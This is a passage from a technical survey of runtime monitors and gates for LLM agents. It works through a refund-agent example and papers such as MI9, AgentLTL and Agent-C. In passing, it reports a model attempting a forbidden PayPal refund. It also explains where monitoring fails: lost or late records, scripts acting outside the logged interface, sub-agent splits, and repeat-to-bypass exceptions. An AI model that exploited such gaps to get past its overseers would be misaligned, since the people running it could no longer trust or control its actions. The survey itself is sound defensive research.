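| 1 | a | b | None | a from the model, b from the run |
| 2 | b, c | a | b with b, a with a | c from the model |
| 3 | d | c | c with c | d from the model |
| 4 | – | – | None | d from the model |
| 5 | – | – | None | Nothing, because the monitor reports that d is missing |

The monitor must process new events before it checks deadlines, as the events at time 2 illustrate. The model's a must be matched by time 2, and the run's a arrives at exactly that time. The run's b, recorded at time 1, must also be matched by time 2, which is when the model's b appears. A monitor that checked deadlines first would raise a false alarm on a run that meets every condition.

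Chupilko and Kamkin allow the monitor to read simultaneous events of the run in any order, which can also cause a false alarm. Suppose R must come before N, the model has already emitted both, and a coarse clock gives the agent's R and N the same time. The definition accepts this because it requires only that R be no later than N. If the monitor reads N first, N has to wait because the model's R is not yet paired. The monitor then pairs the agent's R with the model's R, but the published procedure has no step that retries N, so N stays in the waiting set until its deadline passes. Retrying the waiting events after every new pair would solve the problem. This could matter for agents, because parallel calls may well get identical timestamps.

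### When the monitor chooses the wrong partner

Chupilko and Kamkin (2013) claim, without proof, that their monitor reports a violation if and only if the conformance relation fails. Ivannikov, Kamkin and Chupilko (2014) sketch a proof in *Verifying Correctness of HDL-Model Behavior on the Basis of Dynamical Trace Matching*. The sketch assumes that events with the same name have equally wide windows, as does the 2013 paper.

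To see what the assumption does, suppose the model expects two events named a, with no order between them. The model emits a₁ at time 0 with the window [0, 10], and a₂ at time 1 with the window [1, 2]. The run produces an a at 2 and another at 5. A valid matching exists:

| | a₁, window [0, 10] | a₂, window [1, 2] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid matching | a at 5 | a at 2 | Conforming |
| The monitor's choice | a at 2 | No partner | False alarm at time 2 |

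Both expectations are open when the first a arrives, and the monitor matches it to a₁ because the model emitted a₁ earlier. The window of a₂ closes at that same moment, so the monitor reports a missing output, although it could have matched a₁ later.

Choosing the expectation whose window closes first would give the right answer here. The assumption that all windows for a name are equally wide helps because the event that the model expects first then also has the earliest deadline, so the two rules agree. This assumption would often be false for an agent. For example, the shop has this problem if a refund to a card may take ten minutes, a refund as store credit may take only one, and the abstraction function maps both to R. Giving the two kinds of refund different names solves it.

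The example also depends on the two a's being unordered. If a₁ had to come before a₂, the valid matching would break that order and the alarm would be correct. The 2013 paper's definition uses Mazurkiewicz traces, in which equal events always have a fixed order, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. Ivannikov and colleagues instead use pomsets, which are more general. Their toolkit keeps outputs on one port in order by default, but a developer can set the port to unordered mode.

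With pomsets, even windows of equal width aren't enough. Suppose the windows are [0, 10] for a₁, [1, 11] for a₂ and [2, 12] for b, each event is expected at the start of its window, and b depends only on a₂. Two different runs conform, but each permits only one matching.

| Run | Partner of a₁ | Partner of a₂ | Partner of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a at 3, b at 4, a at 5 | a at 5 | a at 3 | b at 4 |
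| a at 3, a at 11, b at 12 | a at 3 | a at 11 | b at 12 |

If b comes at 4, the a at 3 must belong to a₂, because b may not precede a₂. If the other a comes at 11, it is too late for a₁, so the a at 3 must belong to a₁. The two runs are identical until time 4, so any monitor that assigns the a at 3 as soon as it arrives will be wrong in one of them. The published monitor assigns it to a₁ and raises a false alarm when b arrives at 4, which contradicts the 2014 version of the correctness claim. This alarm is for an unexpected output, but the proof sketch works through only the alarm for a missing output.

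A monitor could keep both matchings open until later events rule one out, but the number of open matchings can grow very quickly. Even without time windows, deciding whether a sequence is a linearisation of a pomset is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst cases. The hard cases require many unordered events with the same name. For an agent, it is usually easier to prevent the ambiguity by including the order number in each event, so that the refund for order 7731 can only pair with the expected refund for that order.

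### What wider windows cost

A wide window reduces false alarms about slow steps, but it also delays alarms and may suppress them. If the shop allows 30 minutes for a notification, it learns that one is missing only after those 30 minutes have passed. A notification that arrives after 29 minutes raises no alarm, even if the shop wanted it within five.

Tolerating early events delays alarms about actions that should not have happened. Suppose the model includes a refund for one order at minute 5 and a refund for another at minute 35, and both appear only as R. The agent refunds the first order twice, at minutes 4 and 8, and never refunds the second.

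| Tolerance on each side | Windows | What happens to the payment at minute 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | [0, 10] and [30, 40] | Alarm at minute 13 |
| 30 minutes | [−25, 35] and [5, 65] | Pairs with the second expected refund, so no alarm |

With the narrow windows, the monitor can't match the duplicate payment to anything, so it reports the payment after five minutes. The wide windows let the monitor count the duplicate as the refund that the agent never paid. Checking order numbers would expose the error with either width, but the alarm would still come 25 minutes later with the wide windows.

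Chupilko and Kamkin call a model time-accurate if its windows extend at most one time unit in either direction, time-approximate if they extend up to several tens of units, and untimed if they are infinite. If the windows are literally infinite, no deadline ever passes, so the monitor would never report a missing notification, a duplicate refund, or even run B's early refund, which would stay in the waiting set forever. An untimed comparison therefore needs another way to decide when to stop waiting, such as a signal that the run has ended.

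### Do time windows suit agents?

In a processor design, a delay is a number of clock cycles, and an engineer can say what it should be. An agent's delays depend on how much text the model writes, how busy the servers are, how long each tool takes and, above all, when the customer answers. A lookup might take two seconds on one run and forty on the next, even if nothing is wrong in either run.

Long runs make this variation expensive. Suppose each window is wide enough for 99% of legitimate steps and a run has 20 timed steps. If lateness in one step is independent of lateness in the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is

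$$1-0.99^{20} \approx 18\%.$$

To bring the false-alarm rate down to 1% per run, each window would have to cover about 99.95% of legitimate steps. If delays have a long tail, the monitor could have to wait hours for a step that normally takes seconds.

The model's speed is another difficulty. A small reference program for refunds could produce all four events within milliseconds of receiving the request, while the agent needs minutes, so the expected times give almost no information about when the agent should act. But if the model always finishes first, the agent can never be early, so the shop can set Δ⁻ to zero and any agent event without a partner causes an immediate alarm. With 30 minutes allowed for lateness and searches filtered out of the trace, the monitor judges all five of the shop's runs correctly.

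| Run | Trace | Verdict | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | V L R N | Conforming | Once the run is over |
| B | L R V N | Violating | At R, because V has no partner yet |
| C | L V R | Violating | 30 minutes after the request, when N is overdue |
| D | L V R N, after filtering | Conforming | Once the run is over |
| E | L V R R N | Violating | At the second R |

None of the comparisons with a single example run could do this. The asymmetry between Δ⁻ and Δ⁺ suits agents because a monitor can detect an improper action as soon as it happens and has to wait only to detect an omission. A gate could apply the same test to each proposed call.

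The 30-minute limit is still a weak point. If the customer leaves to look for her identity card and returns after 40 minutes, V is overdue and the monitor raises a false alarm. Every later event would be overdue as well, because all the windows start from the original request.

Measuring from a more recent event avoids this. *Timed Partial Order Inference Algorithm* (2023), which deals with manufacturing workflows, combines a partial order with clocks that restart at particular events. Timestamps measure time from the start of the whole process, while a clock measures the time since its last restart. The shop could restart a clock at each refund and require

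$$\theta(N)-\theta(R) \le 5 \text{ minutes}.$$

The customer's 40 minutes then make no difference, since the clock starts only after the money has gone out. The remaining interval covers work by the agent and its tools, which is far easier to bound than a conversation. The bounded-response rules in VIGIL count events instead of time, so a slow server cannot trigger them. But filtering the trace changes the count, which also stops increasing if the agent stops acting.

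Most of the shop's policy needs no time windows. The rules that V must come before R and that R may occur at most once concern order and number, so allowing more time would not excuse a breach of either. The notification rule needs a deadline because N can still occur at any time until the run ends. The deadline lets the monitor report a missing N while somebody can still write to the customer.

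## Missing events: skipped steps, late records and lost records

Run C (L V R) has no notification, so a monitor with the time limit from the previous section reports a violation after 30 minutes without an N. But the log would look the same if the agent had notified the customer and the record had not reached the monitor.

| What happened | Did the customer get a notification? | Does N's record ever arrive? | Correct verdict |
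|---|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped the step | No | No | Violating |
| The record is late | Yes | Yes | Conforming |
| The record is lost | Yes | No | Conforming |

The policy has to make a step optional if agents may legitimately skip it, but if records can be late or lost, the monitor has to withhold some verdicts. Loosening the policy to cope with an unreliable log is a mistake, because it also excuses agents that actually skipped a required step.

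### Optional and obligatory events

An event in the reference policy is optional if its absence is not by itself a violation, and obligatory otherwise. Chupilko and Kamkin needed optional events because a processor may cancel an operation that conflicts with another, for example when one write to a memory location immediately follows another. A simple reference model can't reproduce the exact conditions for cancellation, so it emits the operation's output anyway and marks it as optional.

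A cancelled event also cancels everything that depends on it. Let $M_t$ be the set of matched pairs at time t, as in the timed comparison, and let $x \preceq x'$ mean that x′ is either x itself or an event that x must precede. An overdue optional event x is acceptable if

$$\exists y:\ (x,y)\in M_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \forall x' \text{ with } x \preceq x',\ \nexists y:\ (x',y)\in M_t .$$

This means that a run without x contains nothing that depends on x. The next table applies this to the shop's policy, in which R depends on L and V, and N depends on R.

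| Marking | L V R (run C, no notification) | L V (the customer backs out) | L R N (no verification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything obligatory | Caught | False alarm | Caught |
| N optional | Missed | False alarm | Caught |
| R optional | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| V optional | Caught | False alarm | Caught |
| V optional, and nobody declared that R depends on V | Caught | False alarm | Missed |

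If N is optional, run C passes whatever the reason for the missing record. This avoids a false alarm when the record was lost, but the monitor also won't report cases where the agent failed to notify the customer. If the shop knows when a notification is unnecessary, such as when a customer has opted out, it should write that condition into the rule and keep N obligatory for everyone else.

Marking R optional works much better. If the customer backs out after verification, the absence of R removes the requirement for N, so the run L V passes. Run C still fails because the refund took place and N is obligatory.

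This result depends on Chupilko and Kamkin's verbal explanation of the definition. Their formula, taken literally, requires a partner for every overdue obligatory event, even one that depends on a cancelled event, so it rejects L V because N has no partner. Making N optional too would let L V pass, but run C would then pass as well.

The cancellation rule limits the risk of marking V optional. In the trace L R N, the missing V cancels the R and N that the model expects, so the agent's refund matches no expected event and the monitor raises an alarm. This works only if someone has declared that R depends on V, which is easy to forget because Chupilko and Kamkin's toolkit has a separate command for it.

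A checker that enforces order but ignores missing optional events has the same flaw. It would reject run B, where the agent verified the customer too late, but accept a run where the agent never verified her.

Chupilko and Kamkin's monitor discards its record of a cancelled event after a fixed time, which assumes that events further apart than this never depend on each other. An engineer can specify such a limit for a processor, but a customer may leave a refund conversation for an hour, so the shop should keep cancellations until the run ends.

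### Reasoning with gaps in the record

Late and lost records require a different method. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) studies systems whose components timestamp their own actions and report them to a monitor over an unreliable network. Reports may arrive late, out of order or not at all.

The monitor keeps a timeline of recorded moments and gaps. At the start, one gap covers all of time. When a new record arrives, the monitor splits the gap at the record's timestamp. It removes a gap once it has proof that nothing happened during it. The last gap always remains because it covers the future.

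Every condition is true, false or unknown, and the three values combine according to Kleene logic:

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"True or unknown" is true because the unknown part can't change the result. The opposite of unknown is still unknown.

Suppose the agent looks up an order at minute 1, verifies the customer (V) at minute 2 and pays the refund (R) at minute 3. The verification service is slow to report, so the record of V arrives last. The rule is "no R without an earlier V".

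| Record that arrives | Timeline afterwards | Is there a V before R? | Verdict on the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, minute 1 | gap, L, gap | – | None, since no refund is on record |
| R, minute 3 | gap, L, gap, R, gap | Unknown | Unknown |
| V, minute 2 | gap, L, gap, V, gap, R, gap | True | Conforming |

When R's record arrives, the timeline has three places before it to check for a V. Minute 1 counts as false because the event there is a lookup. The gaps on either side of it count as unknown, and "false or unknown" is unknown. A monitor that treats a missing record as proof that nothing happened would raise a false alarm at this point. Once V's record arrives, one of the values is true, so the result is true whatever happened in the remaining gaps before R.

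If the agent really skipped verification, the monitor can report a violation only after it has ruled out a V in both gaps. Basin and colleagues point out that components can make this possible by numbering their records. Suppose the verification service's record 17 dates from before the run and its record 18 from after the refund. No record can be missing between them, so the service did not verify this customer in time. Consecutive numbers from the payment service would not help, because they don't show what the verification service did. If the verification service never sends another record, the gap stays open, so it helps if the service sends records regularly, even when it has nothing to report.

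The same reasoning distinguishes the three explanations for run C. Under the five-minute rule from the previous section, the notification is due by minute 8. If the agent skipped the notification, the verdict becomes "violating" once the monitor has ruled out an N in those five minutes. If the record is late, the verdict is unknown until the record arrives. It then becomes "conforming", even if the record arrives at minute 40, because the deadline applies to its timestamp. If the record is lost, the verdict stays unknown. Numbering may show that record 19 is missing, but not whether it was the notification.

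Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap never changes a verdict from true to false or from false to true, so the shop can act on an alarm immediately. For example, if two refunds for the same order are on record, the rule against paying twice is already broken, and no late record can change that. Waiting for all the records and sorting them first would delay this alarm needlessly.

The guarantee depends on correct timestamps. If the verification service's clock is two minutes fast, V's record is stamped minute 4 and appears to follow the refund. Once the earlier gaps close, the monitor reports a violation that never happened.

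The method also sometimes returns "unknown" when only one answer is possible. If V's record is missing, the statement "V happened or V did not happen" evaluates to "unknown or unknown", which is unknown, although the statement must be true. To avoid this in every case, a monitor would have to decide whether at least one run could satisfy a given rule, and Basin and colleagues show that no program can do this for every rule in their language. This weakness makes some verdicts late or missing, but none wrong.

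In tests, Basin and colleagues' prototype handled hundreds to thousands of out-of-order events per second, depending on the rule. An agent that makes one tool call every two seconds produces half an event per second, so a monitor that handles 500 events per second could cover about 1,000 such agents. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The number of verdicts that would stay unknown matters more, and it depends on how reliable the shop's logging is.

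A gate can often avoid the wait. If a proposed refund has no verification on record, the gate can hold the payment and query the verification service directly.

### MI9 and its reordering window

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach designed for AI agents. It presents a framework from researchers at the bank Barclays that monitors agents and can restrict what they do. The framework turns each rule into an automaton that follows one agent's events. A rule can specify which events matter, their order and how long they may take. Each rule usually covers fewer than ten events so that people can audit it.

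Events may arrive out of order, so MI9 buffers them for a limited time, called the reordering window, and sorts them. It processes events that arrive after the window in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues claim that late events can cause missed violations but never false alarms, and that the system will "never halt a legitimate workflow by mistake".

The rule "no R without an earlier V" gives a counterexample. Suppose the window is ten seconds. The agent verifies the customer (V) at minute 2 and pays the refund (R) at minute 3, but V's record arrives a minute after R's. When the ten seconds are up, the automaton reads an R with no V before it and reports a violation. This is a false alarm, because the refund was legitimate. Basin and colleagues' monitor would have returned "unknown".

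MI9's example has the same problem. A bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds. If the manager approves after 40 seconds but the record of the approval takes another 50 seconds to arrive, the automaton times out before receiving it.

The kind of error depends on the rule:

| Rule | What happened | What the automaton reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund without an earlier verification | Verification, refund | Refund, verification | False alarm |
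| No refund after a fraud warning | Warning, refund | Refund, warning | Missed violation |
| No refund after the order is closed | Refund, closure | Closure, refund | False alarm |

Wang and colleagues also assume that reordering is bounded. If the bound is shorter than the window, every record arrives in time and none of these errors can occur, but then the claim about late events has no cases to apply to. The claim would hold if MI9 raised alarms only for patterns that a late record cannot undo, such as two refunds for the same order. For other rules, MI9 would need a third verdict.

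The published evaluation doesn't support the claim either. None of its reported measures concerns late records. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, and only 0.0121% of its detections were false, but language models wrote the traces and the monitoring logs and then scored the results.

### Which violations remain detectable when records are lost

A monitor can sometimes reach a definite verdict even when some records are lost. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows how to build a monitor that tracks every state the policy's automaton could be in, given what may have been lost, and raises an alarm only if all of those states are violations.

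The automaton for the rule that V must precede R has three states: not verified, verified, and violation, which is permanent. Suppose the log shows how many records were lost at each point, but not which ones.

| Log, with the number of lost records in brackets | Possible states at the end | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| L R N | Violation | Yes |
| L R (1) N | Violation | Yes |
| L (1) R N | Verified or violation | No |

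In the last log, the lost record may have been the verification, so the monitor can't rule out a proper refund. In the log above it, the record was lost after the improper refund, so the loss makes no difference.

Kushwaha and colleagues prove that this monitor never raises a false alarm, and that no other monitor without false alarms could catch more violations from the same log. Their method also yields a stricter monitor, which raises an alarm whenever a violation is possible. It misses no violations, but it flags every proper refund whose verification record was lost. The shop could use both monitors and have a person review any run that only the stricter one flags.

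Lost records are harder to handle when nothing in the log shows that they are missing. Under a test from Kushwaha and colleagues, a rule is still worth monitoring if at least one possible log leaves "violation" as the only remaining state. The next table applies this test to three of the shop's rules. Each column assumes that one kind of record may be lost undetected and that all other records are complete.

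| Rule | V's records may vanish | R's records may vanish | N's records may vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| V before R | A violation is never provable | Provable if the refund's record survives | Provable |
| At most one R per order | Provable | Provable if two refund records survive | Provable |
| N after every R, checked when the run has ended | Provable | Provable if the refund's record survives | A violation is never provable |

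A monitor can't prove a violation if the lost event would have made the run acceptable. If refund records can be lost, the rule against paying a refund twice is still worth monitoring because two surviving records prove a violation, although a single record doesn't prove that the agent paid only once.

Kushwaha and colleagues tested their monitor on random traces for 26 rules about Java programs. Some events were missing from the traces, but the number missing from each gap was recorded in the log. In the mildest setting, recording had a 10% chance of switching off at each step, for about three events at a time. The monitor caught between about 60% and 95% of violations, depending on the rule. With a 30% chance and gaps of about six events, it caught between 15% and about 70%. It raised no false alarms, as the proof guarantees.

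These rates are probably too optimistic for the shop. Random traces can break the same rule several times, which gives the monitor several chances to catch it. An agent may pay just one refund without verification. The experiment also protected the events that start a new monitor from being lost.

Some rules are unaffected by certain kinds of noise in the log. *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, by Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, defines when a property is immune to a given kind of change in the trace, and when a verdict is trustworthy, meaning that it is sure to be correct despite the change. It shows that a property immune to one change of a given kind is immune to any number of them, so only a single change has to be checked. For example, swapping two neighbouring records leaves the number of refunds the same, so the rule against paying twice is immune to any amount of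 reordering. The rule that V must precede R is not immune, because one swap can break it.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, define four basic kinds of noise in a logic designed to compare them:

| Noise | Effect on the log | Example with L V R N |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Removes a record | L R N |
| Reordering | Swaps two neighbouring records | L R V N |
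| Corruption | Replaces a record with another | L L R N |
| Stutter | Duplicates a record | L V R R N |

A single change to the log of a good run can make it look like run B or run E. Stutter is a realistic danger because a logging service that resends records after a network failure may store the same refund twice. If every call has a unique number, the monitor can discard the copies.

The logic can also show how many extra records a monitor needs when the log is noisy. If up to l records may be corrupt, the monitor needs k + l records of an event to be certain that it happened at least k times. With at most one corrupt record, the shop needs three refund records to prove that the agent paid twice.

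Two imperfect logs can be better than one. Suppose one log may have swapped one pair of neighbouring records and another may have corrupted one record. If both logs show L V R N, a theorem by Ferguson and colleagues implies that the first three events were L, V and R, in that order. This establishes that verification came before the refund, but it doesn't prove that the notification happened.

### Why agents' logs have gaps

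Parallel tool calls are one cause of late and lost records. If the agent requests L and V together, each result produces its own record, and the slower call's record may arrive after the agent has moved on. Either record can also be lost on its own. The shop can record the model's request, which lists both calls, as well as the results. The monitor can then detect that V's result is missing, instead of treating the customer's verification as a step the agent never attempted.

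A request without a result is ambiguous. If the refund tool times out, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the monitor should treat R as unknown until it has an answer from the payment service. Parallel calls can also share a timestamp, which Basin and colleagues' method does not allow. Breaking the tie arbitrarily could place V before R when neither came first.

When the main agent delegates part of a job to sub-agents, it splits one procedure across several traces. Wang and colleagues key MI9's automata to the agent's ID. If the main agent delegates verification, its own trace is L R N, and the monitor raises a false alarm. If it creates two sub-agents and each pays the same refund once, neither trace breaks the rule against paying twice, so the monitor misses the violation. MI9 records when an agent creates a sub-agent and tracks the permissions it passes on, so the information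 needed to join the traces may be available. For the shop's rules, the simplest solution is to follow each order number through all the agents' records.

The monitor can draw some conclusions even if the order numbers are missing. Kushwaha and colleagues treat missing identifiers as another kind of loss, in which the log no longer shows which object an event belongs to. Suppose two orders are open, each needs its own verification, and the combined log reads V R R (one verification, then two refunds). The agents either refunded one order twice or refunded an order without verification, so a violation is certain. If the log reads V R, the refund may belong to either the verified order or the other one, so the monitor can't tell whether a violation occurred.

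The most dangerous cause of missing events is actions taken outside the instrumented interface, the part of the system that produces records. According to Wang and colleagues, how much MI9 can record depends on the software an agent is built with. LangChain and CrewAI let it attach its own code to many kinds of steps, whereas simple wrappers around a model provider's API mostly expose the agent's actions. Services that hide their internal steps leave gaps in the record.

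Record numbers don't reveal a refund that a script pays directly, because the recorder never assigns that payment a number and the log looks complete. The monitor may then close a gap that contains an R, and Basin and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies because it assumes that what the components report is true.

The shop can treat each script as a gap in the log that can hide only certain events. Kushwaha and colleagues do something similar for loops in ordinary programs, replacing all the events in a loop with one symbol that stands for everything the loop might have done. If the script has no credentials for the payment service, the gap can't contain a refund, so it doesn't affect the rule against paying twice. If the script does have them, one R in the log doesn't show that the agent paid only once, and the shop needs to check the payment service's ledger.

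## Verdicts before the run is over

A monitor that works during a run has only a prefix, the part of the trace recorded so far. Gaps in the prefix create uncertainty about what the agent has already done. Even without gaps, the monitor can give a final verdict only if nothing in the rest of the run could change it.

### Prefixes that nothing can repair

A prefix is bad if every possible continuation breaks the rule, and good if every possible continuation keeps it. Let T be the set of traces that the rule allows, u the prefix and w a continuation. Then

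$$u \text{ is bad} \iff uw \notin T \text{ for every } w, \qquad u \text{ is good} \iff uw \in T \text{ for every } w.$$

*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) credits these definitions to Kupferman and Vardi. They lead to three possible verdicts, which are "violating" for a bad prefix, "conforming" for a good prefix and "not yet decided" for any other. The first two are final because adding events to a bad prefix gives another bad prefix, and the same holds for good prefixes. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the monitor states for these two verdicts traps.

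Two of the shop's rules behave very differently under these definitions. The table assumes a single order.

| Prefix | No refund before verification | Every refund is eventually followed by a notice | Would the notice rule hold if the run stopped here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Yes |
| L R | Violating | Not yet decided | No |
| L V | Conforming | Not yet decided | Yes |
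| L V R | Conforming | Not yet decided | No |
| L V R N | Conforming | Not yet decided | Yes |

The first V or R settles the verification rule, but the notice rule is never settled. An automaton for the notice rule needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "notice owed". A refund leads to "notice owed" and a notice leads back to "nothing owed", so from either state the run can still end up satisfying or violating the rule.

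A prefix is ugly if no continuation can make it good or bad. As *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out, an undecided prefix need not be ugly. For example, L is undecided under the verification rule, but the next event may settle the verdict. Under the notice rule, every prefix is ugly, even the empty one. A rule with ugly prefixes is now commonly called non-monitorable. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) traces an older, narrower definition of monitorability that admitted only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation has a bad prefix.

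A rule can be monitorable even if some of its violations have no bad prefix. If the shop adds "at most one refund" to the notice rule, the combined rule is monitorable, because extra refunds can turn any prefix into a bad one. But a missing notice still has no bad prefix. The shop therefore needs to know whether the particular violation it fears has a bad prefix, not just whether the rule is monitorable.

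An agent's run ends, so the prefix may turn out to be the whole trace. The usual definitions assume infinite continuations, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping that assumption in runtime verification. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) instead uses finite traces and four verdicts, and splits "not yet decided" in two according to the last column of the table. After L V R, the monitor can report that the rule is currently broken but can still be satisfied.

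### A deadline, or a check at the end

Since no prefix refutes the notice rule, the shop has to change the rule or wait for the run to finish.

| Remedy | When run C (L V R) raises an alarm | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Require the notice within five minutes | Five minutes after the refund | A false alarm on an acceptable notice after six minutes |
| Check when the run ends | When the run closes | A missed violation if the run never closes, or a false alarm if it closes too soon |

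A deadline adds an "overdue" state that the automaton cannot leave, so a missing notice now produces a bad prefix. The end-of-run check keeps the rule as the shop wrote it, but somebody has to decide when a run has ended. A customer may leave a conversation open for days. If the software closes idle conversations after ten minutes, it may close one while the notice is still pending.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses one automaton per rule for both live blocking and later scoring. After a refund without a notice, the notice rule's status is ACTIVE, and the agent may continue. If the session ends there, the status becomes FAIL. Each rule has an assumption about the environment, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorizations. Xiao and colleagues prove that the live and final verdicts agree on every safety property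 if the assumption holds. The verdicts can disagree on the notice rule. In run C, the gate passes every step, but the final check fails the run.

A third remedy is to stop the agent from finishing while a duty is open. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the agent ends its run by calling `done`. If a duty is still open, the gate refuses that call and points the agent to the call that would make progress. In run C, the agent would try to finish, learn that it owes a notice and get another chance to send it. This doesn't help if the agent crashes or runs out of its allowance of calls, because then it never calls `done`.

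### AgentLTL: rules for now and rules for later

*AgentLTL* sorts its rules by whether they have a bad prefix. It stores each tool call as a tuple $(n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$ of name, arguments, result and position. Built-in predicates test whether a tool ran, how often, with what arguments or result, and in what order. Formulas combine these predicates with temporal operators and can quantify over values found in the trace, so one formula can cover every order number. Developers can also add their own yes-or-no functions.

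`Called(verify)` is true of a trace if verification occurs anywhere in it, so the formula "not `Called(refund)` until `Called(verify)`", read literally, passes run B, where verification came too late. `Before(verify, refund)` catches run B because it compares the first occurrence of each. But like MANTRA's `precedes` form, it also fails an agent that properly declined a refund.

For a finished run, *AgentLTL* computes a weighted score. If rule $\kappa_i$ has weight $w_i$ and V is the set of violated rules,

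$$C = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the shop gives verification before refund a weight of 4, and "at most one refund" and the notice a weight of 3 each. Run B then scores 0.6. C and E both score 0.7, because the shop gave a missing e-mail and a duplicate payment the same weight.

During a run, the system checks only enforceable rules, those for which some prefix u is bad:

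$$\exists u\ \forall w:\ uw \not\models \kappa.$$

Before each tool call, the monitor appends the proposed call to the prefix and checks for a definite violation. The notice rule can't be judged until the final score, but a version with a step limit can be enforced once that many steps have passed.

### What blocking did to seven models

The enforcement experiment in *AgentLTL* used artificial arithmetic tools with names like `tool_a`. Twelve workflow templates, with loops, branches and lists, each came in five levels of difficulty. A program generated a correct run of 2 to 50 calls for each task and derived the rules from it. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings:

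- With no gate, software only scored the finished run.
- With block-and-warn, the gate refused a violating call and explained why, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged.
- With soft-block, the gate refused the call and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
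|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
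| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The paper's text describes soft-block as the worst setting for four models, because ending the run prevents the model from recovering. In the paper's figures, soft-block had the lowest compliance for only three models (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), although it gave the fewest correct answers for five.

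Compliance should rise when software refuses violating calls, so accuracy is more informative. Block-and-warn raised average accuracy by two percentage points, but only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models did worse. Without a gate, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the prescribed sequence in only 15% of checks but answered 94% of tasks correctly. Under block-and-warn, its compliance rose to 66% and its accuracy fell to 71%. The gate apparently kept the model from using an approach that worked, and the extra calls after each warning may also have used up its allowance.

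The gate may also have been too strict. Of 135,223 interventions under block-and-warn, 92% concerned the overall sequence or arguments taken from the prompt. *AgentLTL* defines these rules to require only that certain calls occur somewhere in the trace, and in the right order for the sequence rule. Later calls can always supply what is missing, so neither kind of rule has a bad prefix. The gate must have applied a stricter test than the definition, and it may have blocked calls in runs that could still have conformed.

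Models repeated a refused call unchanged in only about 2% of resolved cases, but the exception for repeated calls would still be dangerous at the shop, where an agent could pay an unverified customer by making the same call twice.

### Agent-C: a guarantee for runs that end safely

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for their gate, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Its rules can refer to earlier calls, their results, and data the tools hold, such as who owns an order. One rule from their retail test allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. A function supplied by the tool's developers checks the proposed payee against the order's record, which is the information that would distinguish runs F and G.

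In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, which its instructions forbade. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Agent-C checks each proposed call before it takes effect. It translates the rules Ψ and the trace τ, including the proposed call, into logic and asks an SMT solver whether any continuation satisfies all the rules:

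$$[\![\tau]\!] \wedge [\![\Psi]\!] \ \text{ is satisfiable.}$$

If no continuation can satisfy the policy, the prefix is bad and Agent-C discards the call. With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities are available, it backtracks to the start of the call and generates another. With commercial models, it has to prompt the model again. After a limited number of failed attempts, it records a harmless error event and lets the model continue.

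Checking all the rules together can expose a bad prefix that separate checks miss. Suppose the shop forbids notices to customers who have opted out, but also requires a notice after every refund. Once a customer has opted out, a refund makes it impossible to keep both rules, although neither is broken yet. Agent-C would refuse the refund before the money moved. *AgentLTL* tests its rules one at a time and would allow the refund. The shop may have wanted the refund and forgotten to write an exception, in which case Agent-C's refusal is a false alarm.

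The theorem covers every run that ends in the state End_safe. When the model stops calling tools, the solver checks whether the trace may end at that point. If a required call is missing, the run ends in End_error, which the theorem excludes. Run C would end this way, so the guarantee holds even though the customer has no notice. In the formal model, any message without a tool call ends the run, so a question to the customer between the refund and the notice would also end it.

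The guarantee also needs several things to be true outside the proof:

- The formal rules must express what the shop wants.
- The functions that read the tools' data must give correct answers.
- No other process may change that data. If a human colleague refunds the same order just after the check, Agent-C can't prevent a double payment.

The solver's own limits are less worrying. Kamath and colleagues limited it to two minutes per query. A call goes ahead only after a positive answer, so a timeout can block a legitimate call but can't let a violating one through.

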